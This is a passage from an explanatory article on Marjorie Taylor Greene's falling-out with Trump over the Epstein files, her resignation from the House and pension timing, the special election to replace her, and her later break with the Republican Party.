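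Greene became blunter after November 4, when Democrats won the governor's races in New Jersey and Virginia largely because of the cost of living. She told NBC News that a "revolving door" of foreign leaders at the White House was not helping Americans. Trump said she had "lost her way." He argued that his meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping had protected jobs in Georgia, because China would otherwise have kept its limits on magnet exports.

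### The withdrawn endorsement

The petition had been one signature short for weeks. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, took her seat on November 12, 50 days after winning a special election, and signed it. According to PolitiFact, every Democrat had now signed, along with Massie, Greene, Lauren Boebert of Colorado and Nancy Mace of South Carolina. The petition had exactly the 218 signatures it required, so it would have fallen short if any of the four Republicans had not signed.

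On November 14 Greene sent Trump a text message about the files. Late that evening he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that he was withdrawing his "support and Endorsement" of her. He called her "Wacky," accused her of having gone "Far Left," and said that all she did was complain. He said she was upset because he no longer returned her calls. He wrote that conservatives in her district were thinking of running against her and that "if the right person runs," they would have his "Complete and Unyielding Support."

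Greene posted a screenshot of her text and wrote that it was "what sent him over the edge." She said Trump had lied about her after she had spent her own time and money on him when most other Republicans had abandoned him. She wrote, "I don't worship or serve Donald Trump." The next day he called her a disgrace to the party. He also began calling her a traitor.

She then warned that Trump's attacks had put her family's safety at risk. A week after he stopped supporting her, she wrote that standing up for Epstein's victims should not have led to her being "threatened by the President of the United States," according to *How Marjorie Taylor Greene went from a top Trump ally* (Gringlas, 2025). In the posts that news reports quoted, Trump threatened only her seat. She presumably feared what his followers might do to her family.

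On Sunday, November 16, Trump reversed himself and urged House Republicans to vote for the release, "because we have nothing to hide." Republican leaders then brought up the bill themselves, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Johnson voted for it but told the House that it was badly drafted, could expose victims who wanted to stay anonymous, and would make the government publish accusations that investigators knew were false. Massie's side replied that the bill let the attorney general black out victims' personal details. The House passed it on November 18 by 427 votes to 1, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday November 18th 2025* (2025). Trump signed it the next day.

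The law gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. It also barred officials from withholding records merely to spare someone embarrassment.

### How far Greene had changed

Trump told reporters, "Something happened to her over the last period of a month or ..." Greene said on the talk show *The View* that nothing about her had changed. Her position on foreign wars had indeed stayed the same. Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told Gringlas that she was reacting to what she saw as a change in Trump. Price and Brian Robinson, a Republican strategist, both thought her style had changed more than her substance. She still maintained, for example, that fraud had upended the 2020 election.

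Her position on health insurance is harder to fit into that account. Greene had first run for Congress on a promise to cut federal spending, and the tax credits were federal spending under a law she opposed. She could fairly say that her voters faced higher premiums whoever had written the law, but she was putting lower premiums ahead of the spending cuts she had campaigned for.

Her manner changed more visibly. She apologized for her part in "toxic politics" and went on programs whose audiences mostly disliked her. Robert Garcia, the Democrat who had mocked her public broadcasting hearing, said in November that he was glad she had spoken out about the Epstein files. Robinson, who had worked for one of her opponents in 2020, was open to the idea that she had genuinely changed, but he also wondered whether she was courting women voters for a future campaign. When asked in October whether she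 wanted to be president, she said she hated politics and gave no clear answer.

### Rival explanations

Trump traced the quarrel to the poll he had sent her. He said she was "at 12%" and could not win a race for senator or governor. Axios' *Trump ditches longtime ally Marjorie Taylor Greene* reported his claim that she would have lost even with his endorsement, which he did not intend to give. The 12 percent figure looks odd beside the Journal-Constitution's poll, because a candidate with so little support would normally trail by far more than 17 points in a two-way race. Trump's number may have come from a different question, perhaps about a crowded primary.

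The dates give Trump's explanation some support. Greene gave up the Senate race in May, and her open disagreements with the party multiplied from June. The Journal-Constitution also concluded that Republican resistance to her statewide ambitions had helped cause the break. But almost any dispute in the second half of 2025 would fit an explanation based on events in May, and some of these disputes had begun earlier. Greene also voted for Trump's budget bill in May and sat with him at the parade in June, which would be unexpected from someone bent on revenge. Trump weakened his own case in November by saying that she had changed in the last month or two, when she had been out of the Senate race for about six months.

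Greene's explanation fits the timing of Trump's decision better. He dropped her two days after the petition reached 218 signatures, on the day she texted him about it and days before the House vote. His aides had spent weeks trying to stop the petition. Trump was also trying to unseat Massie, but this is weaker evidence because Massie had also voted against the budget bill.

The Epstein files cannot have been the only cause of the break. Trump put up with Greene's signature for ten weeks, during which she also embarrassed the party over health insurance and criticized his foreign policy. When he withdrew his endorsement, he complained about her appearance on *The View*. Two days later he dropped his opposition to the Epstein bill, but he did not make peace with her. *Trump's breakup with Greene is not the same as others* (Barrow, 2025) reports that he was still calling her a traitor later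 that week, and attributes the break to health care as well as the files.

Greene's broader charge, that Trump had abandoned "America First," depends on which of his promises one counts. He had promised to end wars, and he bombed Iran. According to the Congressional Record's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025), Jim Jordan, who had backed Greene in her first campaign, told the House during the Epstein debate that Trump had also promised to keep Iran from having nuclear weapons and had done it. Argentina is a better example for Greene, since she had always opposed sending money abroad and Trump was now offering its government $20 billion. The policy disputes explain much of her complaints by the fall. Disappointment over the Senate may have made her readier to voice them in public, but the evidence for that is mostly the order of events and Trump's word.

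## Resignation from the House and the election to replace her

On the evening of November 21, 2025, a week after Trump withdrew his endorsement, Greene announced that she would leave the House on January 5, 2026. She posted a video of nearly 11 minutes and a four-page statement on X. Trump told a reporter by phone that it was "great news for the country" and that she had not warned him, according to ABC News' *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she will resign from Congress in January* (2025). Thomas Massie, her ally in the fight over the Epstein files, wrote that he was sad for the country but happy for her.

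### The reasons she gave

Greene wrote that she did not want her district "to endure a hurtful and hateful primary" against a challenger backed by President Trump. She expected to win the primary in May 2026 and Republicans to lose the midterm elections that November. If Democrats then impeached Trump, her party would expect her to defend him after he had spent "tens of millions of dollars" trying to destroy her. She called this prospect "absurd and completely unserious."

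She also blamed House Republican leaders. *MAGA stalwart Marjorie Taylor Greene, who defied Trump on Epstein files* (Price, Mascaro and Amy, 2025) reports her complaint that a year of Republican control had left Congress "mostly sidelined." Her own bills "just sit collecting dust," she said, because the Speaker never brought them to a vote. She accused both parties of running a "Political Industrial Complex" that wins elections by persuading Americans "to hate the other side more," according to Missoula Current's *Marjorie Taylor Greene torches House GOP in resignation announcement*.

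In a post that Hollywood Life reproduced, Trump said Greene was quitting because of "PLUMMETING Poll Numbers" and would have had "no chance of winning" against a challenger he endorsed. He cited no particular poll. The primary never took place, so nobody can say which of them was right about it, but the risk to her was real. Trump's endorsement later lifted Clay Fuller well ahead of 11 other Republicans in the race for her seat, although Fuller did not have to beat a sitting member. Price and colleagues note that many Republicans more moderate than Greene had also stepped down after crossing Trump.

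Time magazine reported that Greene had told allies she was considering a presidential run in 2028. She called the report "a complete lie" and said she was unwilling to make the deals that a presidential campaign requires, according to SAN's *Marjorie Taylor Greene shuts down 2028 speculation; Crockett mocks her exit*. But her resignation statement left room for a return to politics. She wrote that once ordinary Americans realized they held the real power over Washington, she would be "by their side to rebuild it."

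Most of these reasons explain why she would not run again, but not why she left a year early. Her term ran until January 3, 2027. She could have avoided the primary by announcing her retirement and serving until then, and any impeachment by a new Democratic House would have come after she left. Her frustration with Congress and the threats against her better explain her early departure. In a December 9 interview with PBS, Nawaz and Midura's *Marjorie Taylor Greene speaks out about President Trump*, she said her office had reported 773 death threats during her time in Congress. She also said that people made pipe bomb threats against her house and her construction company after Trump called her a traitor. She did not want to wait in office until she was "possibly murdered like Charlie Kirk," the conservative activist whom a gunman had killed that September.

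### The last weeks in office

Greene formally resigned in two short letters dated December 8, which appear in the Congressional Record's *Resignation from the House of Representatives* (2025). She told Speaker Mike Johnson that she was enclosing her "letter of retirement" to Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp. Both letters set her departure for 11:59 pm on January 5, and neither gave a reason. The Record's heading, "resignation," is more accurate than "retirement," which members usually use when they finish a term and do not seek another.

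In the PBS interview the next day, Amna Nawaz asked Greene about her proposal to read out the names of men whom Epstein's victims accused. Greene said the women had not given her their list, that she understood why they were afraid to, and that she would still read it if they did. Nawaz also asked several times whether Greene regretted shouting at President Biden during a State of the Union address. Greene said only that she had already addressed it.

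On December 10, Greene got one of her stalled bills moving. Johnson needed to win a procedural rule vote before the House could take up the annual defense bill, and Greene was among several Republicans voting no. She switched after Steve Scalise, the majority leader, promised a vote the following week on her Protect Children's Innocence Act, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson's new set of promises to squash a House GOP revolt* (2025). Three other Republicans also switched, leaving Massie as the only Republican opposed.

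Her bill would make performing gender-transition surgeries or procedures on minors a felony punishable by up to 10 years in prison (Caldwell, *How Many Democrats Voted Against MTG’s Bill to Outlaw Transgender Surgeries*, 2025). The House passed it on December 17 by 216 votes to 211. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of December 17, 2025* (2025) records four Republicans against it and three Democrats in favor. If those three Democrats had voted no, the bill would have failed by one vote.

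The bill then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Lobby's *Protect Children's Innocence Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no Senate vote. Greene had gotten a major bill of her own through the House less than four weeks after complaining that the Speaker never allowed votes on such bills. She could do this because Johnson had so few votes to spare, and she gave up that leverage by resigning.

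### The effect on the majority

After a new member from Tennessee joined, Republicans held 220 seats to the Democrats' 213 in December. Johnson could lose three Republicans on a party-line vote, according to Foran, Choi and Cohen in *Speaker Johnson’s narrow majority gets a bit more breathing room*. Greene's departure reduced that to two. The next day, House leaders announced the death of Doug LaMalfa, a California Republican, which left the party with 218 seats, Bloomberg Government's *California GOP Congressman Doug LaMalfa Dies Suddenly at 65* (2026) reported. After a Texas Democrat won a special election and was sworn in, Johnson could lose only one Republican, according to Foran, Choi and Cohen in *Johnson can now lose only one vote after Texas Democrat sworn in*. If Greene had stayed, he could have lost two.

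Nawaz said Greene had voted with Trump 98 percent of the time, so Johnson lost a dependable vote on most party-line bills. When she might have rebelled, an empty seat was slightly better for him, because a defector takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The 14th district had no vote in the House until it elected her successor three months later.

### The pension

Critics soon noticed that Greene was leaving just after qualifying for a congressional pension. Members gain a legal right to a pension after five years of service, and those who leave with five years can draw it in full from age 62, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retirement Benefits for Members of Congress* (2023). The National Taxpayers Union's *Marjorie Taylor Greene’s Resignation Timing Secures Her Congressional Pension by Three Days* puts her service at 1,829 days, or five years and three days.

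The pension is small. For members who joined when she did, the yearly pension is 1 percent of their average salary over their three best-paid years, multiplied by their years of service. On a salary of $174,000, five years of service comes to $8,700 a year. The union estimates that she will receive $8,717 a year from 2036, and more than $265,000 in total if she lives to about 85 and the payments rise by 2 percent a year. Some public discussion got the amount badly wrong, and GovExec's *Marjorie Taylor Greene retirement launches speculation about congressional pensions* (2025), an article meant to clear up the confusion, originally had a photo caption that gave the $8,700 as a monthly figure.

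Greene does not seem to have answered the charge herself. Her daughter replied to a critic on X that the pension was money Greene had paid in from her salary, according to The Daily Beast's *MTG's Lookalike Daughter Sets Record Straight on Her Resignation*. That is only partly true, because the government also contributes. Members who joined after 2013 contribute 4.4 percent of their pay, or about $38,000 over five years for Greene. Before interest, that would cover a little more than four years of pension payments. She could not have opted out, because House members who arrived after September 2003 have to take part.

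The pension may well explain why she chose January 5 over December 31. Her bill had already passed by New Year, but she would have lost the pension if she had left then. The pension is a poor explanation for why she resigned at all. Her stake in Taylor Commercial had brought her at least $1 million in 2024 alone, and she could have added about $1,740 to her annual pension by staying another year.

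### The special election

Only an election can fill an empty House seat. Governor Brian Kemp had 10 days to set a date. The day after Greene left, he scheduled the election for March 10, with a runoff on April 7 if nobody won a majority. All 17 candidates, 12 of them Republicans, ran on one ballot, without party primaries.

Shawn Harris, the Democrat who had lost to Greene in 2024, came first with 37.3 percent. Fuller, a former district attorney, had 34.9 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Clayton Fuller (R) defeats Shawn Harris (D) in special runoff election* (2026). Republicans together won about 60 percent, but they split their vote among a dozen candidates, while most Democrats had settled on Harris. Harris had also raised $4.3 million by mid-February, compared with Fuller's $787,000.

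Trump endorsed Fuller and gave a speech in Rome, Georgia, as early voting began. Michigan Public (2026) credited the endorsement with putting Fuller ahead of the other Republicans. State senator Colton Moore, who finished second among the Republicans, won 11.6 percent of the vote.

Fuller beat Harris in the runoff by 72,338 votes to 57,097, or 55.9 percent to 44.1, to serve the rest of Greene's term. He called it a "completely dominating performance," according to WABE's *Fuller wins special election runoff to succeed Marjorie Taylor Greene* (2026). His margin was about 12 points, compared with 29 when Greene beat Harris.

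The results are weak evidence that Greene was the stronger candidate or that her quarrel with Trump had damaged the party in her district. About 378,000 people voted in the 2024 race, when Trump was on the same ballot, but only about 129,000 voted in the runoff. Harris's vote total was 42 percent of what he received in 2024, while Fuller's was 30 percent of Greene's. That could mean that Republicans stayed home, that some of them switched to Harris, or both. Fuller also lacked the advantages of a sitting member.

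Democrats were also gaining in special elections across the country. *Republican Clay Fuller wins special election to replace Marjorie Taylor Greene* (Howard, 2026) describes Fuller's reduced margin as part of a trend since Trump's return to office. But Trump had carried the 14th district by 37 points in 2024, and Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, called the shift to a 12-point win the largest Democratic swing in any special election since then. Local factors such as Harris's money, his familiarity from the earlier campaign or irritation at the resignation may have added to the swing, but the vote totals cannot separate their effects.

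The 2024 results are a better guide to Greene's standing because she was on the ballot. Her winning margin was about 8 points smaller than Trump's in the same district, which suggests that some of his voters did not like her even before the two fell out.

### After Congress

Greene has continued to attack Trump since leaving Congress, and on June 22, 2026, she broke with his party too. After Tucker Carlson said he was "out" of the Republican Party, she wrote on X that she and many others were "DONE with the America LAST Republican Party" but were not becoming Democrats (Walker, 2026, *Marjorie Taylor Greene joins Tucker Carlson in ditching the GOP*). She had told Axios the year before that she would not become an independent. Just before the November midterms, she told CNN that the vote was a "complete referendum" on Trump's "betrayal" of his promises, citing foreign wars, the Epstein files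 and the cost of living (Gibbs, 2026, *Marjorie Taylor Greene says midterms are referendum on Trump's "betrayal"*). Democrats won, as she had predicted when she resigned, and Trump questioned whether the elections were honest. Greene replied that the defeat was "100% on him" (Henderson, 2026, *Marjorie Taylor Greene Says Midterm Loss Is 100% on Trump*). She also asked his supporters whether he had ever prosecuted anyone over the 2020 election, whose result she had once fought to overturn.
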